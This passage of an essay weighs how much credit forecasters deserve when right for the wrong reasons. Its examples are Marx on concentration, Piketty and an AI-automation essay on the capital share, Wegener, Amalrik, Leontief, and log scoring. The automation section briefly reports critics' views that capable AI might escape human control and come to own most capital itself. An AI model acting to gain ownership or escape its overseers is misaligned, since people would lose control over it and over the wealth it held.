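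This test depends on the argument in the text and does not require the forecaster's later opinion, which is unreliable because forecasters have reputations to protect. If the text gives no answer, the scorer should leave a blank and not count it for or against the forecaster.

### Four criteria

One can compare the mechanism in a forecast with the actual one in four respects:

- **Initial cause.** Did the process start from the cause that the forecaster named?
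- **Intermediate steps.** Did the events that he placed between the cause and the outcome happen, and did anyone observe them?
- **Beneficiaries.** Did the people he expected to gain from the process gain from it?
- **Intervention.** Would blocking the mechanism he described have prevented the outcome?

The climber and gunman examples show that the initial cause is too easy to match. The climber's wish and the gunman's shot both match what the agent had in mind, and almost any two economic processes share a cause if traced back far enough. Beneficiaries are also easy to match, since the climber is free of the weight whichever way he lets go. A mismatch in beneficiaries is more informative, because if different people gained, the process probably differed somewhere.

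Checking the intermediate steps gives the right answer in both cases, because the climber never decided to let go and no bullet hit the victim. The steps must also be observed, since someone defending the forecast can always suppose that a missing step happened unseen.

An intervention tests a forecast's mechanism only if it blocks a step that distinguishes the forecast from rival explanations. Without his wish, the climber would not have let go, so blocking the wish makes the drop look intentional. But he would have let go even if something had prevented him from deciding to, because his nerves made him let go. Likewise, a bulletproof vest would not have saved the gunman's victim. Brewer makes a similar point about the climber, a woman in his version, whose letting go depended on her belief and desire but not on the fact that they gave her a reason to let go.

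Testing a mechanism by intervention can mislead when there is a backup cause. Suppose rust closes the engineer's bridge in March, and a barge would have rammed the pier in April. Stopping the rust would not have kept the bridge open all year, yet the engineer was right about the rust. Checking the intermediate steps works better in such a case. Economists also cannot rerun history, so they have to look for times and places where a law or an accident blocked the mechanism.

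A mechanism is therefore a match if its distinctive steps occurred and, without a backup cause, blocking them would have prevented the outcome. It is a mismatch if those steps did not occur, or if the opposite occurred. It is a partial match if only some of the steps occurred.

### Superstar firms and centralisation

The initial cause in Marx's account of centralisation, the cost advantage of larger firms, fairly well matches the model Kwon and colleagues use to illustrate their findings. In the model, each firm chooses between an old technology and a new one that costs more up front but less for each further sale, and only the more productive firms find the new one worthwhile. This cost structure is close to what Marx described. But in the model some firms are more productive to begin with and grow large as a result, whereas Marx mainly argued that firms are more productive because they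 are large.

Some of the intermediate steps also match Marx's account. Sales moved to cheaper producers, and concentration rose with investment in technology. The fate of small firms matches less well. They survive in the model of Kwon and colleagues because customers do not treat their products as perfect substitutes for those of large firms. The United States also has far more corporations than it had in 1930. Marx did leave some room for small firms in trades that large-scale industry had not yet reached. The importance of mergers is still unknown, so that part cannot be compared.

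Marx was less accurate about who would benefit. He expected a shrinking group of magnates to keep all the advantages of large-scale production. If they had, one might expect profits to have risen relative to sales as concentration increased. Kwon and colleagues found no such long-run trend in the ratio of American corporations' net income to their sales. The ratio collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined gradually until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. Investment funds have also spread the ownership of large firms, though share ownership remains very unequal.

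American banking comes closest to a test by intervention. Kwon and colleagues found that banking became more concentrated when restrictions on banking across state lines were lifted. This suggests that the restrictions had limited an advantage held by large banks, but it does not show where that advantage came from. Marx's mechanism included mergers, which antitrust policy can block. Concentration had no significant relationship with the number of federal antitrust cases, so mergers may not have been essential, although the number of cases is a crude measure of how many mergers the government prevented.

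A better experiment would be to give a small, unproductive firm a lot of capital. If Marx was right, the firm should soon compete with the leaders. In the model of Autor and colleagues, it would stay behind because capital does not change its randomly assigned productivity. Nobody has tried this across an economy, but the largest American firms of 1990 had plenty of capital and nearly all of them had dropped out of the top ten by 2025, so capital alone was evidently not enough to keep them there.

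Centralisation is therefore a partial match. Marx was right that cheaper producers would take business from the rest and that scale would matter, but less right about where the winning firms' advantage comes from and who would own those firms.

### Housing and the theorists of rent

Accumulation clearly does not match what happened in housing. Rognlie's evidence indicates that the process began with a shortage of homes, so an accumulation account gets both the initial cause and the intermediate steps wrong. Many of those who gained were workers who owned their homes. The effects of intervention also count against accumulation. In Rognlie's model, less saving would have increased housing's part of the capital share, while building more homes would have reduced it.

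David Ricardo described something closer to this half a century before *Capital*. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), he supposed that the same labour and capital produce 100 quarters of corn on the best land, 90 on the next best and 80 on the third. While there is enough of the best land for everyone, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population needs the second kind as well, a farmer will pay up to 10 quarters a year to farm the best land instead. When the third kind comes into use, the rent of the best land rises to 20 quarters, although its owner has not saved or built anything. Ricardo expected rents to keep rising as population grew, at the expense of profits.

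The American journalist Henry George took the idea further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that population growth and better technology both raise the price of well-placed land, especially in cities, so landowners absorb much of the gain from progress while wages lag behind. He proposed taxing away the rent of land and leaving wages and buildings untaxed.

Ricardo and George deserve much more credit for forecasting the rise in housing income than Marx or Piketty. In their accounts, as in Rognlie's, demand grows faster than supply can, the price rises, and owners receive more without having added anything. The match is only partial, because both men were explaining the rent of land, and Rognlie attributes more of the increase in American housing income to buildings than to land. The beneficiaries also differ, since homeowners are a far larger group than the landlords Ricardo had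 in mind.

Ricardo's and George's wider forecasts did badly. Income from land under farms, offices and factories shrank as a share of the total. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, much less than in the distant past. He adds that the figure is much higher if it includes urban land, which is valuable because it is near other people. George put great weight on this source of value, so his account fits modern housing fairly well, and better than Ricardo's does. But he was wrong about the economy as a whole, because pay grew a great deal after 1879 and landowners did not take most of the gains from progress.

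### A mechanism that may start later

A mechanism may also start operating only after a forecaster describes it. Suppose an engineer says that road salt is rusting a bridge's cables, but the city spreads only sand. Ten years later the city switches to salt, the cables rust and the bridge closes.

Piketty may turn out to be in this engineer's position. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work. They do not predict when that will be.

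Their case about the past rests mainly on evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, but they also point to two patterns that should have been different if it did. Most innovations save labour, whereas inventors should have concentrated on making capital more productive. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. It should have accelerated, because capital could have sustained growth by itself and each technical advance would have made it multiply faster.

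Trammell and Patel's argument about the future depends on full automation, by which they mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but production would not need them. At present, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few workers to use it. Under full automation this limit would disappear, and robots would stay useful as they multiplied. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor would be above one, so accumulating capital would raise the capital share, which Trammell and Patel expect to approach 100 percent.

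Income would then depend on what people own. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in real estate, and a cheap house can't be used to make robots or computers. They suggest 0.95 as an illustration. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

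Inequality would stop there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, partly because many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. Accumulating capital would no longer limit the gap by lowering returns and raising wages. Those who were richest at the transition and kept saving, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything. Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel see a progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

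The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make capital a better substitute for labour and raise the capital share, but he doubts that the share would approach 100 percent. He argues that this would require either that capital and labour be perfect substitutes or that capital grow without limit. The second condition holds only if the return on new capital always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, new capital must earn 33 percent, however much of it already exists. If it ever earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

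Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless if robots were perfect substitutes for it seems too strong, because a worker who can do exactly what a robot does is still worth as much as the robot's services cost. The labour share would approach zero only if robots came to vastly outnumber workers or became extremely cheap. His point about depreciation is a serious objection to the extreme outcome in the essay, but a weaker one to Piketty, whose forecast of a rising capital share didn't require it to reach 100 percent.

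Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers while labour still matters. If savers require a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it, and workers will earn less because they have less capital to work with. This may be a good reason to avoid the tax, but it does not count against the mechanism, because in his argument the tax lowers wages by reducing accumulation. If a government imposed the tax and wealth stopped concentrating, that would be evidence that accumulation had been the cause.

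Other critics doubt that the condition will be met. Ben Thompson replied to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds the logic sound but expects people to keep preferring human-made content and human company, even if AI can do every job. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, raises the same possibility, using the term "relational sector" for work that customers value because a person does it. Trammell and Patel accept that some jobs may stay human. Their argument fails only if people shift spending towards those jobs as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody knows yet whether people will, and Trammell and Patel do not say in the essay how large a shift would defeat their argument.

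Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* reports a different doubt, raised by Noah Smith. He argues that because energy and computing power are limited, even an AI that is better at everything would be kept for the most valuable tasks, and people would do the rest. This describes a world where capital is still scarce, which Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation excludes. Smith's argument is therefore relevant to whether full automation will arrive, but has little bearing on what would follow.

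The review adds its own objection that voters or revolutionaries would force redistribution long before a few owners held everything, which is close to Marx's own ending. Such redistribution would make the essay's predicted outcome false without showing that its mechanism was wrong, because Trammell and Patel, like Piketty, describe what happens if nobody intervenes.

Some critics question who would benefit. Thompson finds it odd to suppose that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Commenting on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, argues that AI systems will probably come to own most capital themselves. Wealth would then be concentrated, but not among the heirs that Piketty or Trammell and Patel had in mind. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complains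 that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Piketty had no reason to state the assumption of human ownership in 2013, so his text doesn't address it.

Suppose that full automation arrives and wealth concentrates as Trammell and Patel expect. Piketty would have described most of the intermediate steps correctly: the rich save more, earn higher returns and pass on their fortunes, while the return on capital holds up as capital grows. Intervention would also support his account, since a capital tax would slow the process. But automation would have started the process, whereas Piketty held that capital had for centuries been replacing labour easily enough. His mechanism would partly match the future, but his account of the past would still be wrong. Similarly, the engineer's warning about salt was false when he gave it, even though salt eventually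 closed the bridge.

Trammell and Patel would deserve the credit for naming the condition. Their mechanism requires machines that can reproduce themselves with little human labour, so forecasters could look for such machines before the outcome arrives. Forethought lists how to measure this ability among the topics of an interview with Trammell. If machines gained it and the capital share then rose as capital accumulated, forecasters would have observed the step that was missing from the past Piketty described.

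## What a forecaster can deserve credit for

A forecaster can be wrong about the mechanism and still deserve some credit. How much depends on what the credit is for, and people who disagree about a forecast often have different things in mind:

- accuracy: the outcome happened
- skill: the forecaster foresaw the outcome through competence and not by luck
- support: the outcome is evidence for the theory behind the forecast
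- guidance: people who acted on the forecast would have done better than people who ignored it

Someone who calls a coin toss correctly is accurate but not skilled. A skilled forecaster who gives many events a 95 percent chance should find that about one in twenty does not happen. Suppose an engineer forecasts that a bridge will close because its cables are rusting, and the city replaces the cables and keeps the bridge open. The forecast was inaccurate but was excellent guidance.

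*What is a "Good" Prediction?*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It counts a prediction as instrumentally good if believing it led people to act better, and as epistemically good if it matched the true probability of the event. The most profitable bet on a match is to put everything on the team that will win, but nobody can know which team that is, so the best a bettor can do is give each team its true chance of winning. Even after the match, as the essay acknowledges, we often have little idea what that chance was, because a single result is weak evidence about it. This makes the accuracy of a forecast much easier to establish than the skill of the forecaster.

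The essay also suggests that a prediction is usually instrumentally good if it assigned a probability above 50% to what happened. That may be enough for a bettor, who only wants to know who will win, but people who want to change an outcome also need to know its cause.

### Guidance on the capital share

Suppose a government in 1975 had known for certain that the capital share would rise, and had wanted to prevent it. It could not have chosen a policy from the forecast alone, because each possible cause calls for a different one.

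| Supposed cause | Policy | What the policy leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Tax wealth, so that large fortunes grow more slowly | The shortage of homes and the markups of dominant firms |
| Dominant firms | Block mergers and make it easier for customers to switch | Rents and house prices |
| Scarce housing | Allow more building | The profits of dominant firms |

In Rognlie's model, less saving increases housing's part of the capital share, so a wealth tax that discouraged saving would have worked against the government's aim. The tax would still have raised money to redistribute. That may be reason enough to have it, but that reason does not depend on any forecast about accumulation.

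"Dominant firms" is also too vague a diagnosis to act on. If these firms grew because their costs are low, breaking them up would sacrifice some of the savings. If they grew because regulators were lax, breaking them up could lower prices with little loss of efficiency. The dispute between Autor and colleagues and the New York University group therefore matters in practice, even though both sides agree that sales have become more concentrated.

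People who only want to prepare for an outcome often don't need to know its mechanism. A government that wanted revenue from capital's growing share of income could have taxed all capital income at one rate without asking why the share was growing. But a government that relied on Marx's explanation and taxed only industrial profits would have chosen badly, because in France, Britain and the United States the long-run growth was in housing.

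### The argument that only outcomes count

Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) contains the best-known argument for judging a theory by its predictions alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict things that nobody has yet observed.
2. A useful theory explains a lot with a little. It has to leave out most of the circumstances, so its assumptions are always false as descriptions.
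3. False assumptions are therefore no reason to reject a theory.
4. The only relevant test is whether its predictions agree with experience.

Friedman's most famous example is an expert billiard player. One can predict his shots very well by assuming that he calculates the angles with complicated formulas, even though he does not.

Friedman was writing about support for theories, and by his standard, Marx's correct prediction that capital would concentrate does not make the mechanism irrelevant. Friedman thought that a theory earns confidence by surviving many chances to be wrong, so a single success counts for little. Marx's failed predictions of a shrinking number of owners and a revolution also count, because he derived them from the same theory. A mechanism also implies predictions about the steps on the way to the outcome, and the turnover among America's largest firms is evidence against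 reinvested profits as the cause of concentration.

Friedman himself had reason to care about mechanisms, as another of his examples shows. The leaves on a tree grow as if each had calculated where it would get the most sunlight. Friedman still preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests in many more circumstances.

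The second step of the argument also treats leaving out a small influence and naming the wrong cause as the same kind of falsehood. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum leaves out air resistance, but it is nearly right for a ball dropped from a roof because air slows the ball so little. As Friedman noted, the same formula fails for a feather, so one has to know something about air to know which objects the formula suits. Naming the wrong cause does harm whenever that cause and the real one would lead to different outcomes.

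A simpler argument comes from betting. One commenter on *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, another LessWrong essay, makes it about a fencing bout:

1. A bet on a fencer pays if he wins.
2. He can win in several ways, for instance by scoring more touches or because his opponent forfeits.
3. A sensible bettor considers every way of winning when estimating the fencer's chances.
4. Any of these wins therefore confirms the bettor's prediction.

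This argument is correct about accuracy, and its third step matters most. Suppose a bettor gives the fencer a 60 percent chance of winning on touches and a 5 percent chance of winning by forfeit. If the opponent forfeits, the bettor can fairly say that his 65 percent allowed for it. A bettor who reached 65 percent by considering only touches collects the same money, but he overlooked the possibility of a forfeit. Marx gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how much he allowed for causes he did not name. The next section covers how to score forecasts that include probabilities.

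The commenter adds that someone whose decision depends on how well the fencer fences should predict that rather than the result. This is good advice, and in giving it the commenter concedes that a prediction of the result may be no use for other decisions. A second commenter gives the placebo effect as an example. Many treatments work, but not in the way people expected, and this can lead to poor decisions. A doctor who thinks a pill works through its chemistry, when it works only through the patient's expectations, may prescribe a higher dose.

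### The argument that a lucky hit earns little

An essay that Econlib published in 2018 argues that people admire correct predictions too much. Its argument has three steps:

1. Nobody admires a person for calling a coin toss, because a correct call shows no understanding of the coin.
2. Someone who predicts a recession or an election correctly but is wrong about the cause has not shown understanding either.
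3. Such a person therefore deserves little credit for being right.

The essayist applies this to his own view that border walls do not work. Someone who held that view might have predicted that Donald Trump would fail to slow illegal immigration, and by late 2018 the prediction seemed to have come true. But Trump had not built the wall, so the essayist gives himself no credit. He still considers a correct prediction better than an incorrect one, but says the size of the advantage depends on whether the expected mechanism also operated.

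The border-wall example is about support, and there the argument is very strong, because a wall that does not exist cannot show whether walls work. The coin toss and the essay's remarks about the 2008 recession are about skill. Several well-known people who predicted that recession did very poorly in the following years, so the essayist thinks they may have been lucky.

Skill is harder to judge than the coin toss implies, because a forecaster who names the wrong cause may still understand much of the situation. The essayist accepts something like this when he discusses the 2016 election. He has more respect for forecasters who saw that the electoral college favoured the Republicans but expected Trump to lose than for pundits who expected him to win because voters liked his views. Trump won with 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton, so the first group had identified something that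 decided the result.

Grading forecasts this way requires knowing the true cause, which is often disputed. The essayist believes that tight money caused the 2008 recession, and he recalls nobody who predicted it for that reason. An economist who blames the banks would credit different people. One commenter on the essay describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Big events are rare, so a forecaster's record of hits and misses contains a lot of luck. Judging the reasoning as well reduces the influence of luck but introduces the judge's prejudices.

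Another commenter objects that a utilitarian should want accurate forecasts of the consequences of actions, not stories about them. The economist Scott Sumner asks in reply whether stories don't help produce reliable forecasts. The objection also undermines itself, because forecasting the consequences of an action requires some idea of what causes what. The essayist says he would have respected someone who called the economy of 2008 uncertain and dependent on monetary policy. Such a person would have told the central bank what to do about a recession without predicting one.

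*Right for the Wrong Reasons* is stricter. It begins with an example from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he too has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. He had reasons for his belief, but it is true by luck.

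The essayist then imagines predicting that he will win a fencing bout, which goes to the first fencer to score 15 touches. He loses fourteen touches in a row, and then his opponent is so violent that the referee disqualifies him. The essay's argument about this bout is:

1. The prediction of a win contained an unstated belief about how the win would come about, by 15 touches.
2. Nothing of the sort happened.
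3. The win therefore does not show that the method behind the prediction would work again.
4. Giving credit for such wins encourages people to trust bad methods.

In another version of the bout, the essayist scores the first fourteen touches, and then the referee disqualifies his opponent for throwing his mask across the hall. The essayist would very likely have won anyway, but he refuses even partial credit for his forecast. He recommends making two predictions at the start, one that he will win and one that he will score more points.

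Splitting the prediction is good advice, but refusing credit for both bouts ignores a difference between them. A LessWrong commenter called royf has a better account. If he had bet on the essayist in the first bout, he would collect his prize but feel that he had backed the wrong athlete, because the belief that the essayist was likely to win was false. In the second bout that belief was true, and the fourteen touches are better evidence for it than the victory is. On this view, the prediction was about how likely the win was, and everything that happened in the bout is relevant to judging it.

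The strict rule is also unfair if it applies only to hits. Another commenter asks whether the essayist would reward him for being wrong for the right reasons, and suspects that otherwise he would lose credit he is due. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions, gives each an 80 percent chance, and 80 come true. If a judge strikes out ten hits because they had unexpected causes, the forecaster is left with 70 and looks overconfident. But ten of the misses may also have been accidents, as when a fencer who was predicted to win leads by fourteen touches and then sprains an ankle. A judge who corrects for luck must also count those ten as hits, which brings the total back to 80.

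### Sosa's archer

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa gives a more precise account of success through skill. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when a skilled archer releases an arrow perfectly but one gust of wind blows it off course and another blows it back on target. Sosa applies the same distinction to beliefs and holds that knowledge, at least of a basic kind, is apt belief.

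A forecaster, unlike an archer, doesn't usually cause the result, so a forecast is apt only if the forecaster's competence explains why it agrees with the outcome. Suppose the engineer inspected the cables carefully and found rust, but a barge closed the bridge. His forecast was adroit and accurate but not apt, because his inspection had nothing to do with why it came true. The same is true of the prediction that he would win the bout, made by the essayist who led by fourteen touches. If he also predicted that he would score more points, that prediction was apt.

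Sosa allows for some luck. An archer's shot can be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it, as long as none did. Likewise, a forecaster does not lose credit just because a war or an epidemic could have upset the forecast.

A skilled forecaster can also explain that skill badly. Friedman's billiard player pots the ball because he is good at billiards, even if his explanation of how he does it is muddled. An experienced doctor may recognise a dangerous illness at a glance and then give a mistaken reason for the diagnosis. The doctor's success is still apt, because it comes from years of looking at patients. A wrong mechanism is therefore evidence against skill but does not rule it out.

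If a forecaster's stated reasons don't indicate skill, the best evidence of it is a long record of success, preferably on the same subject, as a commenter on the Econlib essay points out. The record has to be long because, with so many forecasters, some will succeed by luck. If 1,000 people toss coins to predict whether each of the next five years will bring a recession, about 31 of them will be right every time. Marx left no such record. He made a handful of large forecasts about a single process, and several of them would be right or wrong together.

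### Which part of a theory a success supports

How much an outcome supports a proposed mechanism depends on what else people know. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that the bridge's cables are badly rusted, and that a badly rusted bridge has an 80 percent chance of closing within the year, compared with 20 percent for a sound one. If we learn only that the bridge has closed, the probability of bad rust rises to 80 percent. If we then learn that a barge closed it, the probability falls back to about 50 percent, because a barge is as likely to hit a sound bridge as a rusty one. It may fall slightly lower, because a rusty bridge might have closed before the barge arrived.

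Marx's successful forecast likewise gives some support to his theory until we look at the causes. Rognlie's figures show that scarce housing raised the capital share, so the rise no longer supports a theory of accumulation. The growth of large firms still supports part of the theory because some of the steps Marx described did occur, but it is hard to say which part it supports.

Many philosophers of science think that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle unless the theory were at least approximately true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false. For example, physicists once explained light as a wave in the ether, an invisible substance that filled all space. The wave theory correctly implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, even though the ether does not exist.

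Philip Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), distinguishes the parts of a theory that scientists use to solve problems from the things that only seem to have to exist for the theory to be true. The prediction of the bright spot depends on how waves add up when they meet, not on what the ether consists of, so its success supports only the claim about waves.

Stathis Psillos made the test more exact in *Scientific Realism* (1999). A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if it meets three conditions:

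1. Together with the rest of the theory, it implies the prediction.
2. The rest of the theory does not imply the prediction without it.
3. No other available hypothesis could take its place, unless someone invented the replacement just for that purpose.

Marx forecast that the largest firms would hold a growing share of production. His theory of surplus-value fails the test, because the forecast still follows if larger firms produce more cheaply and cheaper producers win customers, wherever profit comes from. Reinvested profits also fail, because Marx himself said that credit and joint-stock companies could pay for large-scale production. The cost advantage of size passes, so the forecast's success supports that part of his theory. Other economists shared that part, however, and the success gives little support to what made Marx a Marxist.

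In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford objects that this way of dividing a theory relies on hindsight. Defenders of old theories use present-day science to decide both which parts of a theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two lists agree. Scientists at the time often considered the parts that were later discarded essential. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, for example, had no doubt that space was full of ether.

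Psillos replies that scientists have sometimes known which parts of a theory they needed. In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace published work on heat without deciding whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles, because their results did not depend on the answer. The objection is much weaker where such evidence exists.

For Marx, the evidence is mixed. He built his whole account on surplus-value and would surely have denied that it was dispensable. But other explanations of large firms were available before 1867. Charles Babbage wrote a chapter on the causes of large factories in 1832, and John Stuart Mill wrote one on large-scale production in 1848. Neither needed a theory of surplus-value. By Psillos's third condition, a careful reader in 1867 could have seen that the growth of large firms would not prove Marx right about where profits come from.

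### Wegener and the drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since drifted apart. He pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, to rock formations that continue from one to the other, and to fossils of the same land and freshwater species on both sides of the ocean. He suggested that a force from the Earth's rotation had pushed the continents towards the equator and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon had dragged them westward.

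The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces Wegener proposed were far too weak. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after other researchers had found that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. The continents ride on large plates, whereas Wegener had imagined them ploughing through the ocean floor. The main force on the plates seems to be the weight of their cold edges sinking into the Earth's interior.

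Wegener deserves a great deal of credit for concluding that the continents had moved, even though he was wrong about the forces that moved them. His evidence was rocks and fossils, and his argument did not depend on the forces. In the 1929 edition of his book, he wrote that he had established the movement from evidence without assuming a cause, and that the theory's Newton had not yet appeared. Stanford's objection does not apply, because Wegener separated the evidence for movement from the question of its cause decades before geologists accepted drift.

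His conclusion was also apt in Sosa's sense, because drift had produced the matching rocks that led him to it. He was less successful in predicting new measurements. He relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by more than 10 metres a year, and he expected further measurements to confirm the movement, but the plates move by centimetres a year.

The theory was also a useful guide. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those at home, and he found many more similarities without needing to know what had moved the continents.

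Marx cannot claim credit on quite the same grounds as Wegener. Most of the drift had already happened when Wegener wrote, so he could infer it from its traces. The concentration that Marx forecast was mostly still to come, so he had to rely on a mechanism to conclude that it would continue. A forecaster with less direct evidence of the outcome depends more on the mechanism, and loses more credit if the mechanism is wrong.

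### Amalrik and the war with China

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik also had to rely on a mechanism. In his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, published in English in 1970, he argued that the state was too rigid to reform itself and that its people felt little loyalty to it. He expected the state to drift into a long war with China, beginning between 1975 and 1980. The war would exhaust the government, the countries of Eastern Europe would break away, Germany would reunite, and the non-Russian republics would leave the union.

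Much of this happened. Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. On accuracy alone, Amalrik was right about the collapse, but it came seven years after the date in his title, and there was no war with China.

Amalrik expected a war to trigger the collapse of an already weak union. He was largely right about the weakness, since national movements in the republics did help to break up the union once the central government lost control. But the trigger was economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt at reform, which loosened the government's control over the republics, rather than a war. The reforms also contradict part of his argument about the weakness, because he had not expected the leadership to attempt serious change.

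Counting the Soviet war in Afghanistan as the war with China that Amalrik predicted would make his forecast less specific after the event. He chose China because he expected a war large enough to strip the rest of the country of troops, and the war in Afghanistan was much smaller. Soviet leaders also carried out something like the test by intervention described earlier. They avoided a war with China, and Gorbachev restored normal relations with Beijing in 1989, but the union still collapsed two years later.

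Amalrik nevertheless shows more skill than a lucky guesser. He named several consequences of the collapse that were far from obvious in 1970, and he had seen ordinary Soviet life during his exile in a Siberian village in the 1960s. His forecast resembles the bout in which the fencer leads by fourteen touches. The weakness he had observed was real and contributed to the result, even though an event he did not foresee brought it about. A longer record would make this judgment more certain, but he died in 1980. Many other people had predicted the end of the Soviet Union since 1917, and some were bound to look perceptive in 1991.

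The usefulness of his forecast depended on who was using it. Soviet leaders who wanted to save the union would have learned to avoid a war that was not going to destroy it. Western governments could have used the forecast to prepare for a breakup, for example by planning what to do with nuclear weapons in republics that became independent. They would not have needed to know the right trigger for that, though a reliable date would have helped.

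### Leontief on Marx

The economist Wassily Leontief judged Marx in much the same way in a 1938 paper. McQueen (2008), in *Prognostications*, quotes his praise of "an unsurpassed series of prognostications fulfilled". Leontief's list includes the increasing concentration of wealth, the rapid elimination of small and medium-sized firms, the limitation of competition, steady technical progress with a growing role for fixed capital, and business cycles as violent as ever.

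Leontief thought that Marx's strength lay in his realistic knowledge of capitalism, and that neither his analysis nor his method could explain his successful forecasts. He compared Marx to people with a knack for judging character, who predict how others will behave as well as professional psychologists do. Marx had theories as well, but other economists who tried to build on them mostly failed. According to Leontief, a reader who wants to know what profits, wages and capitalist enterprises really are can learn more from *Capital* than from a dozen textbooks. Carter (1976) notes that Leontief's *Essays in Economics*, which collects his general theoretical work, also includes an occasional paragraph on "the significance of Karl Marx as reporter of facts".

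Leontief gave Marx credit for accuracy and skill but little for support. This position is coherent, but neither of the two opposed arguments allows it. Counting only outcomes gives no reason to rate Marx's theories below his forecasts, while refusing credit for a wrong mechanism means treating the forecasts as luck. Leontief did not dismiss all of Marx's theory, however. McQueen traces Leontief's tables to the second volume of *Capital*, where Marx connects investment in production with investment in consumption.

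Leontief's praise looks less secure now. He presented the paper at the end of 1937, when the American economy was falling back into depression and business cycles were plainly violent. Recessions were much milder in the decades after the Second World War. The concentration of wealth was a doubtful success even in 1937, because war and inflation had already destroyed many large fortunes. Many small firms survived, although medium-sized ones lost much of their share. Leontief's list also leaves out the predicted revolution and the worsening lot of the worker, and we can't judge a forecaster's skill from his successes alone. Several items on the list, such as the elimination of smaller firms and the limitation of competition, are so closely related that they hardly count as separate successes.

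His explanation has held up better than his list. Marx knew a good deal about factories, partly from the reports of British factory inspectors and partly from Engels, who worked for a cotton firm in Manchester. He made much less use of statistics on the whole economy, as Piketty complains. If Marx's skill came from observation, he should have done best on the subjects he had observed most closely, and that is roughly what happened. He was right that production would move to larger firms with more machinery. He did worse on the number of owners and on pay, where knowing about cotton mills helped less.

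## Scoring the outcome and the mechanism separately

Leontief praised Marx's forecasts and doubted his theories, but he had no way to measure how good each was. If a forecaster gives probabilities, a scorer can calculate one score for the outcome and another for the mechanism, then add them to score the whole forecast.

### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100 percent scores 0, one who gave it 50 percent scores −0.69, and one who gave it 10 percent scores −2.30. Scores closer to zero are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the rule to a 1952 paper by Good and, like most recent papers, reverses the sign so that lower numbers are better.

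The log score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating the probability he believes. Simpler rules often lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a forecasting website, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six, which has a true chance of about 17 percent. Someone who says 17 percent averages 0.72, but someone who says 5 percent averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 to the exaggerator's −0.54.

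The log score also doesn't depend on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among things that did not happen. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls this property locality. It matters for mechanisms because there are usually several candidates. Suppose there are three, and the first one occurs. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 40, 60 and 0 percent, and another gave them 36, 32 and 32 percent. The first forecaster gets the better log score, −0.92 to −1.02. The quadratic score, a popular alternative, is twice the probability given to the truth minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. On this score the second forecaster wins, 0.39 to 0.28, despite giving the truth a lower probability. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, thinks students would find such a result unfair in an exam.

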